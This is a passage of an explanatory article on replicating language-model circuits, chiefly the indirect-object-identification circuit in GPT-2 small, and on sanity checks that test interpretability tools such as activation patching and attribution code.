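# Replicating language-model circuits on new tasks to test interpretability tools

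## What replicating a circuit means and what it tests

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers design the training process but not the procedure the trained network uses to reach an answer, and they almost never know what that procedure is. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the procedure from the network itself. One typical result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and of the connections between them that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

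A claim about a circuit rests on software, experimental choices and human judgement. Replicating the circuit means repeating the analysis with something changed, such as the tool, the task, the wording of the prompts or the model, and checking whether the result is the same. Some researchers do this because they doubt the claim. Others accept the claim and use it to test a new tool. One experiment can serve either purpose but can hardly serve both at once, because it has to trust either the claim or the tool in order to test the other.

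### Inside a transformer

Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, does the same. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model does this task, which they called indirect object identification (IOI).

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token position, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes only the token and its place in the text. Every later part of the network reads from the vector and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of its starting value and everything added so far.

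Attention heads and MLP blocks add to the vector that the model keeps at each position. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query at the position it is updating, and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that key's position, and the weights add up to one. The head then carries over a transformed copy of the vector at each of these positions, called the value, in proportion to its weight. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to the vector at a single position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Researchers number both layers and heads from zero, so "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9.

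After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to add up to one gives probabilities. For two candidate answers this leads to a simple identity:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ P(Mary) / P(John) ]

The left-hand side is the logit difference, the usual measure in this kind of work. When it is zero, the two names are equally likely. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and measured an average logit difference of 3.56. At exactly that value, the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

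Since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and see how the model's behavior changes, which is called ablation. The simplest version replaces a component's output with zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a fixed offset, so they replaced each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The choice of reference sentences matters. Theirs had the same grammar as the test sentences but three unrelated names, so the average no longer contained the fact that one name occurs twice. An average over the test sentences would have preserved that fact, because it is true of all of them, and a head whose only function is to signal the repetition could have looked unnecessary.

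Ablation shows only that a component matters. Activation patching also gives evidence about what information it carries. It requires two prompts of equal length that differ little but have different correct answers. Here, these are the original prompt above and a counterfactual prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and saves the output of one or a few heads. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replaces those heads' output with the saved output, recomputes everything downstream, and measures the logit difference. If it shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the patched heads carried information about who was giving. If it doesn't change, either the heads carried no such information or another component compensated for the patch.

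### The circuit for indirect object identification

A short algorithm solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small implements this algorithm. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a version of activation patching that isolates the influence of one component on another.

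The circuit first detects the duplicate name. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position. Previous token heads and induction heads together reach the same result indirectly. At the word "went", previous token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", induction heads then attend to "went" because it carries that record. Earlier work had found that induction heads continue repeated sequences (having seen A followed by B, they raise the score of B after the next A). In this circuit, their output mostly points to the earlier name.

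S-inhibition heads then act at the final word, "to". The S stands for the subject of the second clause, John. These heads attend to the second "John", pick up the signal that the name is a repeat, and pass it into the queries of the next group of heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John".

That next group, the name mover heads, also acts at the final "to". A name mover attends to names earlier in the sentence and copies whatever it attends to into the output. With "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To test whether these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the vectors at name positions, passed them through each head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. For the three name movers, it was there more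 than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Some of the best evidence for the inhibition step comes from activation patching. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on prompts in which the two names had swapped roles, as in the counterfactual prompt above. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so patching four of the 144 heads was enough to reverse the answer. Using further sets of prompts, they separated two signals in these heads' output, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. The position signal had more than twice the effect.

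Two classes of head do not fit the algorithm. Negative name movers attend to names as name movers do but lower the attended name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong. Backup name movers do little until the ordinary name movers are ablated, and then they take over the copying. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

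| Class | Number | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

That makes 26 heads, the figure in the 2022 preprint. The abstract of the conference version, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), gives 28, as does the abstract of an *Interpretability in the Wild* workshop paper. All three give seven classes. The abstracts do not list the heads, so we cannot tell from them which two account for the difference. Anyone who scores a tool against "the IOI circuit" should therefore state which list of heads they used.

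Even the list of 26 heads is not clear-cut. Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their classes because their attention spreads over other tokens as well. The eight backup heads are those that exceeded a 2% effect threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. The circuit also covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and their contribution remained unexplained.

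### Four kinds of replication

People use the word "replication" for at least four activities, and they test different things.

| Activity | What stays the same | What changes | What is under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code | Code, method, task, model | Machine, software versions, sometimes the random seed | Whether the code runs and yields the published numbers |
| A new tool on the old task and model | Task, model, published circuit | The tool | The tool |
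| The old method on a new model | Task, method | The model | How far the claim reaches beyond the model it came from |
| The old method on a new task | Method, usually the model | Task and prompts | The method's usefulness on unknown ground, and any claim that circuits share parts across tasks |

Rerunning a project's code often fails. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them done by AI agents and ten of them human-written repositories. It assessed reproducibility (whether the code runs and an independent run gives the reported result) separately from generalizability (whether the finding holds on a new model, new data or a related task). Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, most commonly because models would not load, arrays had the wrong shape or packages were missing. One failed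 checklist item was enough to count, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten results were false. A clean rerun also does not mean that a result is true, since a bug in the original code will produce the same wrong number again.

When researchers try a new tool on the original task, the published circuit serves as the expected answer. IOI suits this well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary along known dimensions, and there is an existing literature to compare with. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), for example, traced IOI in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as sums of a few simpler features. The result agreed closely with the published heads. It also showed small differences between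 the mechanism for "When Mary and John..." and the one for "When John and Mary...", a distinction that earlier work had not drawn. The agreement is good evidence for the tool. The differences are harder to judge because the published circuit doesn't cover them, so they could be a discovery or an artefact.

Replicating a circuit in a new model tests whether the claim generalizes, but it first requires defining "the same circuit". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 6 in one model need not correspond to head 6 in another, even when both have the same architecture and training data. Trott suggests that circuits could instead match if their components perform the same function, sit at a similar relative depth, appear at a similar stage of training, connect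 to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. He treats matching function as the minimum. He then studied heads that attend to the previous token in four small models, each trained with nine different seeds. The heads appeared at strikingly similar points in training, but their positions varied considerably more. Someone who looks only for matching positions could therefore miss a circuit that exists in the new model.

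Whether a circuit appears to replicate can depend on the depth of the analysis, as with IOI on GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look and found a small set of heads acting directly on the logits, but some of these did not attend to the two names, which suggested to them a more complex behaviour than in GPT-2 small. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a fuller reproduction, done before studying a second task that GPT-2 small handled badly. This reproduction found all the components of the original circuit, with minor differences, such as one active negative name mover instead of two. The fuller study deserves more weight, but the two findings can both be true, since a model may contain every part of the original circuit as well as other heads.

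Replicating a circuit in a model with a different architecture tests the method as well as the claim. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes applying the IOI task to Mamba, a recurrent model without GPT-2-style attention heads, as a check on whether existing tools work on that architecture at all.

On a new task, the method has to find a circuit that nobody has described, so there is no published circuit to compare it with. An intermediate option is to keep the task and change the prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the published IOI circuit on prompt formats other than the one used to discover it, including some that repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. The published circuit is still the expected answer in this case, and the experiment tests whether it explains the task or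 only one way of phrasing it.

### Why a failed replication is ambiguous

Suppose a researcher applies the method that worked on IOI to a different task, such as completing an acronym, and finds a few scattered heads with weak effects instead of the orderly structure they expected. At least four explanations are possible.

The code may be wrong. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit meant to ease this problem, describes practitioners combining several codebases and writing custom glue code for each combination of discovery method, evaluation criterion and intervention. An array of the wrong shape will stop the program, but a misaligned token position can go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues drew their names, places and objects from single-token words so that positions lined up across sentences. If an answer word in a new task takes two tokens in one prompt and one in the other, every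 later position shifts, and the code still produces results even though it is patching the wrong positions.

Alternatively, the code may work correctly but the method may be unsuited to the case. In the IOI circuit, for example, the three name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but knocking them all out causes only a 5% drop because backup heads compensate. A method that rated heads only by the damage their removal does could therefore dismiss the name movers. If the new task has backup heads too, we should expect such a method to find weak effects.

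A mismatch may also come from an error in the published claim or from the replicator misreading it. A tool that recovers 25 of the 26 IOI heads and misses one backup head near the 2% threshold has not clearly made a mistake. Some apparent disagreements come from the choice of measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI at roughly 80%, while Wang and colleagues have the right name ahead in 99.3% of cases. Both can be correct, because the higher figure compares only the two names and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues put the average probability of the right name at only 49%, so a third word could still be the most likely in many cases. A newcomer who expected 99% and measured 80% might mistake the difference for a bug.

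Finally, there may be no error, and the tasks may just differ. The model could complete acronyms with other components, or with a mechanism in the MLP blocks that an analysis of attention heads would mostly miss.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar ambiguity within a single analysis. It divides reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. When a test fails, either the hypothesis or the division into parts was wrong. The second explanation is plausible for attention heads, since researchers have found single heads that serve several unrelated functions.

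On a known circuit, most of these explanations can be set aside. The task and model are the original ones, so a real difference between tasks can't explain the result. A few marginal heads may be in doubt, but if a tool finds no trace of the name movers, something has gone wrong somewhere. On a new task, all four explanations are possible again, and there is no known circuit to check the result against, so success is as hard to interpret as failure. A program that ranks components will produce a ranking for any input, and a person who has just read about name movers can usually find a head that looks like one.

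A sensible order is to test the tool's basic operations on cases where the correct output is certain, then check that the tool recovers a known circuit, and only then try the new task, with controls that would expose a spurious finding. A failure on the new task is much easier to interpret if the code and the method have already passed these tests, because fewer explanations are left.

In January 2023, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability needed concrete cases, understood in detail, on which people could see how well a technique performs and what it misses. Nanda is an interpretability researcher who created TransformerLens, a software library for reading and editing a model's activations, and he made the argument in a series of posts on open problems in the field that he had begun the month before. He was sceptical of any claim about a neural network's internals, and of any technique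 said to work in general. He proposed using the known circuits to find techniques that recover them, then applying those techniques to new circuits and working these out as fully as possible, to build up a feedback loop. At the time he counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. He granted that one could reasonably call IOI a cherry-picked task on a tiny model, but he thought it had still taught people a good deal, including the existence of backup heads.

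His argument seems right about the order of work, but it carries a risk that using three circuits, or even 20, does not remove. Researchers found the IOI circuit by patching attention heads, so grading a new tool on its agreement with that circuit partly measures how closely the tool resembles head patching. A tool will get a lower score for detecting something that patching cannot.

Several of the projects Nanda suggested were replications of IOI itself. The simplest used a set of Stanford models that repeat GPT-2 small with five different random seeds, to test whether the same circuit arises each time. Almost nothing but the seed changes, so the original code should work with few modifications. Another project used GPT-Neo, a model of about the same size that seemed to perform IOI by combining MLP blocks. A search restricted to attention heads could therefore find almost nothing in GPT-Neo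 even if the code were correct. GPT-Neo could also help test a guess by Wang and colleagues that backup heads are a by-product of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. GPT-Neo's training did not use dropout, so finding backups for its name movers would be evidence against the guess.

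## Checking that a tool's basic functions work

Patching code returns a number even when it patches the wrong thing, and researchers usually don't know what the number should be. But a transformer's structure fixes the results of some operations regardless of what the model has learned, so these operations make good tests of the code. A researcher can run the seven checks below on GPT-2 small, which fits on a laptop and has several heads whose behaviour is already familiar.

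To access a model's activations, some tools reimplement the model in their own code, while others wrap an existing implementation, usually the one in the transformers library from the company Hugging Face. TransformerLens reimplemented models until April 2026, when its maintainer announced version 3, which wraps the Hugging Face model, as another library, nnsight, already did. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called any divergence between the reimplemented models and Hugging Face's "a latent source of bugs". The old loader still works, so both kinds of code are in use.

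### The logits should match the original model's

One basic test is to run the original model and the instrumented one on the same tokens and find the largest absolute difference between their logits. The two models have the same weights and should compute the same function, so their logits should differ only by rounding error, which can arise when the two programs add the same numbers in a different order.

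TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical sizes for this error. With 32-bit numbers and the plain "eager" attention code on both sides, the difference is usually below 0.00005, and 0.0001 or more is suspicious. A faster attention routine raises the limit to 0.0005. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the limit is 0.01. Wang and colleagues picked out backup heads using a threshold of 2% of their average logit difference, which is 0.07, and low precision can blur effects of that size.

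A small difference can also come from a bug. Running both models in 64-bit arithmetic can show whether it does. The longer format carries 29 more binary digits, so rounding error should shrink by a factor of about 500 million, while a difference caused by a bug will stay the same size.

To locate a bug, it helps to compare the residual stream with the original model's after each layer and find the first mismatch, starting with a one-token prompt. A single token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the queries and keys are. If the two models match on one token but not on ten, the fault is probably in the queries, keys, position encoding or attention mask. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, so the output of layer 5 is entry 6. Overlooking this offset is a common mistake that makes correct layers appear wrong.

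Another false alarm comes from the start-of-sequence token, which some tools put before the text. Whether a model expects one depends on its tokenizer, and two models with the same architecture can differ. Passing token numbers instead of text guarantees that both implementations get the same input. The processor can also affect the results. According to TransformerLens' *Tests*, the library avoids Apple's graphics chips unless the user opts in, to guard against results that diverge without an error message.

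Some mismatches between TransformerLens and Hugging Face are deliberate. Before a component reads the residual stream, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned numbers. TransformerLens' old loader folds these learned numbers into the next weight matrix, which leaves the model's function unchanged. It also centres the matrix that produces the logits, which shifts every logit at a given position by the same amount. The raw logits then differ from Hugging Face's, but probabilities and logit differences still match, so the check should compare those.

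The new loader doesn't change the weights unless the user turns on the setting described in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. Someone who moves an old notebook to version 3 and forgets this setting will get the right logits but the wrong attributions for individual components.

Folding can also clash with the tuned lens, which reads intermediate predictions from the residual stream and applies the final normalisation itself. The Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 small with folding switched off because the learned scale would otherwise be applied twice.

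Loading an unusual model into a tool can require extra checks. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code for loading a GPT-2 without layer normalisation into TransformerLens. The library overwrites eps, a small constant that normalisation adds to the variance before dividing. Left alone, this would restore normalisation in a model trained to work without it. The code therefore sets eps to a trillion, so large that the variance no longer matters, and then prints logits from both implementations side by side.

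### The parts should add up to the whole

The final residual stream is a sum, so a tool that claims to return every term should return terms that add up to it:

final vector = token embedding + position embedding + head outputs + attention biases + MLP outputs

In GPT-2 small, this means 170 vectors at each position: two embeddings, 144 head outputs, 12 biases that the attention layers add after their heads, and 12 MLP outputs. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.ActivationCache* documents a function that splits the residual stream into labelled terms like these.

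If the sum is wrong, subtracting it from the true vector leaves a remainder that can help identify the error. A remainder that is the same for every prompt and position suggests a missing bias. One that depends on the position but not on the words suggests missing position embeddings. If the remainder changes with the words, the tool has probably left out a component or split an array into heads along the wrong axis.

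This sum also supports a common method, direct logit attribution, which credits each component with its direct contribution to an answer's logit. The contributions add up only if the researcher holds the scale of the final layer normalisation fixed, because the scale depends on all the components. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework whose attribution step fixes this scale and reports how far the contributions fall short of the true total. A large shortfall means the attributions are unreliable.

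Two tools can pass this check and still give different results for zeroing the same head in the same model. Each head adds a bias to its values. Since its attention weights sum to one, this bias contributes the same vector to the output wherever the head attends. TransformerLens can move that vector out of the heads and into the attention layer's bias. The layer's output stays the same, but zeroing a head then leaves the vector in place, whereas zeroing it in the unprocessed model removes the vector. Patching between prompts avoids the problem because the vector is the same in both runs.

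The sum also can't detect mislabelled heads. If the tool calls head 6 "head 7", the total doesn't change.

### Some patches have known results

In the original prompt from the IOI example, John gives the drink, and in the counterfactual, Mary does. This illustration uses invented values for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", +3 on the original and −3 on the counterfactual. GPT-2 splits each prompt into 14 tokens, at positions 0 to 13, and the prompts differ only at position 9, the name of the giver.

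In the simplest test, the researcher saves activations from the original run and patches them back into the same run. The score should stay at +3, since every later calculation gets the same inputs as before. If the score changes, the code could have saved activations at one point in the layer and written them to another, matched them to the wrong prompts within a batch, or stored them in a less precise format. Dropout may also have been left on, which makes each run different.

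Patching a run with itself also gives +3 if the code does nothing, which can easily happen by accident. TransformerLens makes changes through hooks, which are functions that run when the model reaches a named point. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook that returns nothing leaves the activation unchanged. If a researcher builds the patched array but forgets to return it, the code will still pass the self-patching test. Researchers therefore also need a test in which a working patch has to change the answer.

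The causal structure of the model supplies several. In the table, activations from the counterfactual run replace those in the original run.

| Where the patch goes in the residual stream | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Position 9, before layer 0 | −3 | The whole input now equals the counterfactual input |
| Position 13, before layer 0 | +3 | Both prompts have "to" here |
| Any of positions 0 to 8, at any depth | +3 | Tokens cannot attend forwards, so these vectors are the same in both runs |
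| Positions 9 to 13 together, between any two layers | −3 | Everything that differs between the runs has been replaced |
| Position 9, after layer 11 | +3 | Only the last position feeds the prediction, and no attention layer remains |
| Position 13, after layer 11 | −3 | The prediction depends on this vector alone |

These results should hold to within rounding error for all the logits at the last position, not just the logits for two names. In a sweep over every layer and position, they form the edges of the map. Only the interior, where information about the giver moves from position 9 to position 13, gives evidence about how the model does the task.

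The start-of-sequence token can cause an off-by-one error here. If the tool adds one and the researcher counts without it, position 9 is the comma before the giver's name. The text is the same in both runs up to and including the comma, so patching there before layer 0 leaves the score at +3 instead of changing it to −3. If the researcher had started with single heads, the same mistake could have looked like a finding that no head mattered at the giver's name.

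An effect at positions 0 to 8 points to another kind of misalignment. One prompt may contain an extra token, or the program that generated the counterfactuals may also have changed an earlier word. When a batch contains prompts of different lengths, the software pads the shorter ones, so the last position may hold padding instead of "to". Bayat Makou and colleagues deal with this by using the attention mask, which marks the real tokens, to find the last one in each prompt.

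The direction of the patch matters when copying code. TransformerLens' example runs the corrupted prompt and inserts activations from the clean one. With the invented scores, a complete patch in that direction raises the score from −3 to +3, so a researcher who mixes up the directions will misread the sign of every effect.

Another quick test is to rerun the original prompt without a patch after the last patched run, to check that no patch is still active. It should score +3. In TransformerLens, a hook added outside the usual temporary block stays attached until the user removes it, and would alter every later run, including the baseline, without warning.

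The other test checks head numbering by patching head 9.6, saving the outputs of all heads, and comparing them with those from an unpatched run. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so only head 6's output should change in layer 9, and none should change in earlier layers. An off-by-one error would be easy to miss in the results themselves, because head 9.7 is also in the published IOI circuit, as a backup name mover.

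### Keeping everything and keeping nothing

To score a circuit, a tool keeps some components and ablates the others. If it keeps all of them, the score should equal the original model's, +3. If it keeps none, the score should equal that of the fully ablated model.

That second score depends on the replacement values. If they come from the counterfactual run, the score should be −3, because both prompts end in "to" and everything the components add at that position now comes from the counterfactual. If the tool uses zeros or fixed averages, the score can't be predicted, but it should be the same for both prompts, because the final vector then contains only the embedding of "to", its position and some constants. If the original prompt still scores higher than the counterfactual, a component missing from the tool's graph is passing on information about the giver.

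A tool that confuses the components to keep with the components to ablate will give −3 when set to keep the whole model and +3 when set to keep nothing. If a tool gives, for example, 2.6 instead of 3 with everything kept, splitting the model into components has already changed it, perhaps by dropping a bias.

Many tools rescale the score. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this formula in their software, CircuitKIT:

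F = (circuit's score − counterfactual score) / (original score − counterfactual score)

Keeping every component gives F = (3 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 1. Keeping none gives 0 if the replacement values come from the counterfactual, but may not if they are zeros. A model with every component set to zero might have no preference between the names and score 0, so F would be (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5 and the empty circuit would appear to recover half of the behaviour. Computing F for the empty circuit under each kind of ablation, before interpreting it for any other circuit, would expose this problem. So would comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size, which CircuitKIT also does.

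When the original and counterfactual scores are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and F can take nearly any value. CircuitKIT marks these cases as invalid, as well as cases where the counterfactual score is higher than the original.

### Gradient estimates should agree with small patches

Exact patching takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching saves time by estimating each component's effect as the change in its output multiplied by a gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that output. This estimate is a straight-line approximation, so it should be very good for small changes and may be poor for large ones.

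One can test the gradient estimate by moving one head's output only part of the way towards its counterfactual value. In another invented example, a 10% step changes the score by 0.052 when the gradient predicts 0.050, and a 1% step changes it by 0.00502 when the gradient predicts 0.00500. Making the step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, as it should for a smooth function. If the error shrinks only tenfold, the gradient is wrong, perhaps because the code took it from the wrong run or position. An estimate that is always zero suggests that something has cut the component off from the gradient calculation. Very small steps need 64-bit arithmetic, because otherwise rounding error dominates the result.

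A disagreement at the full step is not evidence of a bug. The model's response may simply curve.

Integrated gradients deal with this curvature by averaging the gradient over many points between the two inputs. The method has an exact check of its own. Let x be the original prompt's embeddings, x′ the counterfactual's, and m the score. Then

Σ (x − x′) × average gradient of m along the line from x′ to x = m(x) − m(x′)

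where the sum runs over every position and every entry of the vectors. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. In the invented example the total should be 3 − (−3) = 6. All of it should come from position 9, because the embeddings are equal everywhere else. A total of −6 means that the code subtracted in the wrong order, and a total of 5.7 that gets closer to 6 with more points just means that there were too few.

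The rule applies to the input embeddings. Scores for heads in different layers don't have to add up to 6, because a later head often passes on an earlier head's effect, and the sum then counts that effect twice.

### Known heads should show up where expected

The last check uses induction heads, which researchers have already found in language models. The input is a list of random tokens, say 50 of them, repeated once. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the model can predict the second half only from the repetition. In the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, 49 positions back. A head's induction score is its average attention weight at that distance.

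In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 should score high. On the same input, the IOI circuit's duplicate token heads, such as 0.1 and 3.0, should attend 50 positions back, to the earlier copy of the same token, and its previous token heads, such as 4.11, should attend one position back.

This catches errors that the exact tests can miss. A tool that numbers heads from one, or splits an array into heads incorrectly, may make the same mistake when reading and writing, so a patch will still look consistent. The familiar heads, however, will appear in the wrong places or not at all. If every stripe of attention is off by one position, the error is in the position indexing. An input of 100 random tokens without a repeat is a useful control, because a head that still attends strongly 49 positions back is not responding to repetition.

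A tool that can read attention weights may not be able to change them. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model may transform the weights after the point where the tool reads them. It is worth editing a head's weights to confirm that the logits change.

### What the libraries check for you

nnterp, a thin layer over nnsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, runs some of these checks automatically when it loads a model. It tests whether the outputs have the expected shapes, whether attention weights sum to one, whether interventions change the output, and whether skipping layers preserves causality.

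*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives an example of why this helps. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return an array of activations instead of a tuple containing that array. Code that took the first item of the tuple would now get only the activations for the first prompt in the batch. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day. Shape errors were also among the most common failures in the audit by Bai and colleagues, but those tended to stop the program.

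TransformerLens has a longer procedure, run by a command in its *verify_models* module. The command compares the wrapped model's output with Hugging Face's, then tests hooks and gradients, weight processing and generated text. By default, it tests the ten most downloaded unverified models of each architecture. Larson puts the number of supported models at 9,000, so a model can be on the supported list without having been verified.

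| Software | What it tests | When |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Logits against Hugging Face, hooks and gradients, weight processing, generated text | When a developer adds an architecture, or on command |
| nnterp | Names, shapes, attention weights, whether interventions have an effect | Each time a model loads |
| Murano | Whether each step has the inputs it needs, and of the declared type | Before each step |
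| CircuitKIT | Token alignment, answer length, the model's accuracy, strength of the logit difference | Before the search for a circuit |

The nnterp documentation suggests that a model that loads successfully is probably working. Dumas is more cautious and calls the tests sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. This caution seems right, because most faults in a replication come from the user's own prompts and indices, which tests run at loading time don't check. For example, nnterp's four tests would not catch a patch mistakenly applied at the comma.

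Murano and CircuitKIT, both from the summer of 2026, build more of the work into the software. In Murano, a researcher lists an experiment's steps, such as recording, patching and measuring, in order. Each step specifies its inputs and outputs. The software warns the user if two steps store their results under the same name, since one would overwrite the other. It also writes locations in a standard form. For example, "L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1" means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last position. These features prevent mix-ups between libraries, but they don't show that the values are right, since activations from the wrong prompt still have the correct type.

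The two studies that Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced provide better evidence. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they patched each head's output at the last token. The three heads whose patches lowered the score most were the three published name movers, and the two that raised it most were the published negative name movers. A tool with wrong head numbers or positions would be unlikely to get this result.

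The other results of the IOI reproduction matched expectations less closely. Patching the name movers' queries through the S-inhibition heads should have lowered the score. It did for heads 9.9 and 10.0, by 29% and 23% of the gap between the two prompts, but for 9.6 it raised the score by 5%. Averaging out all three name movers raised the score from 3.484 to 3.520, whereas Wang and colleagues saw it fall by 5%. Backup heads could explain why the score barely changed. The result for 9.6 has no obvious explanation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether other prompts would change it.

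The second reproduction used a much larger model, LLaMA-2-13B. Earlier research had found a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. Murano's interventions closely matched the published results. Adding that direction to false statements moved the model's judgement 88% of the way to "true", compared with 85% in the original, and subtracting it from true statements moved the judgement 98% of the way to "false", compared with 97%. Classifiers trained to read truth from the activations matched the original less well, with accuracies differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

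CircuitKIT can find circuits, score them and then use them to change the model. Seth and colleagues have tested six of its thirteen search algorithms across several model families, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. CircuitKIT runs on TransformerLens 2, so users who compare its models with Hugging Face's have to account for folded weights.

CircuitKIT's most useful safeguard for a new task is that it inspects the data. It discards pairs of prompts with different numbers of tokens, which removed 69 of the 334 pairs in one dataset about refusing requests. It then grades the dataset green, yellow or red using eight core checks, including whether each answer is a single token and whether the model can do the task at all. It also warns the user when both prompts in a pair call for the same answer, as they do when the counterfactual is a paraphrase. A green grade means that the data suit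 the algorithms, but the user still has to make sure that the prompts differ in the way they want to study.

### What correct code leaves open

Code can pass all of these checks and still lead to a false conclusion, because the method may not measure what the researcher thinks it does. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* describes such a case in a four-layer model, where later heads consistently remove what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution counts the earlier head's output and its removal as separate contributions, and all the contributions add up to the right total. But a researcher who looks only at the earlier head will credit it with an effect on the answer that the later heads cancel.

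Scoring methods can mislead in the same way. When Seth and colleagues ran their six main algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small, one of them, ACDC, recovered only 21% of the behaviour. ACDC removes connections one at a time and returns however many are left, but the comparison required a fixed number of components. Seth and colleagues attribute the low score to converting ACDC's output to meet this requirement rather than to its search.

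Another of the six, contextual decomposition, recovered 89% of the behaviour on the same measure, and 100% with everything outside the circuit set to zero. Yet none of its top fifteen components was a head in the published circuit, and twelve were MLP blocks. It may have found part of what the MLP blocks contribute, which Wang and colleagues left unexplained. It may instead have missed the circuit and scored well because the measures were too lenient. The code could be working correctly in either case.

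## Trying the tool on a circuit that is already known

Once the code works, the researcher runs a positive control by applying the tool to a behaviour whose circuit is already known and checking whether the tool recovers that circuit. If it does, a messy result on a new task is less likely to be due to a flaw in the tool.

Researchers can take their reference circuit from a published analysis of an ordinary trained model, such as GPT-2 small. The model is realistic, but nobody can be sure that the analysis is right or complete. Alternatively, they can build a model and choose both the algorithm it carries out and the components that implement it. They know the correct circuit almost for certain, but the model may not resemble one that ordinary training would produce.

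The reference circuit also has to involve parts of the model that the tool can analyse. The published IOI circuit consists only of attention heads, so it is a poor test for a tool that analyses MLP blocks. Researchers testing such a tool need a task that the model performs mainly with its MLP blocks, and one of the best studied is greater-than.

### The greater-than circuit

A sensible way to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" is with a two-digit number above 11, and GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on such numbers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) worked out how in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Since many answers are acceptable, they measured a difference between two sums of probabilities instead of a logit difference:

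probability difference = P(any year after the start) − P(the start year or any year before it)

Their counterfactual prompts use a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no answers.

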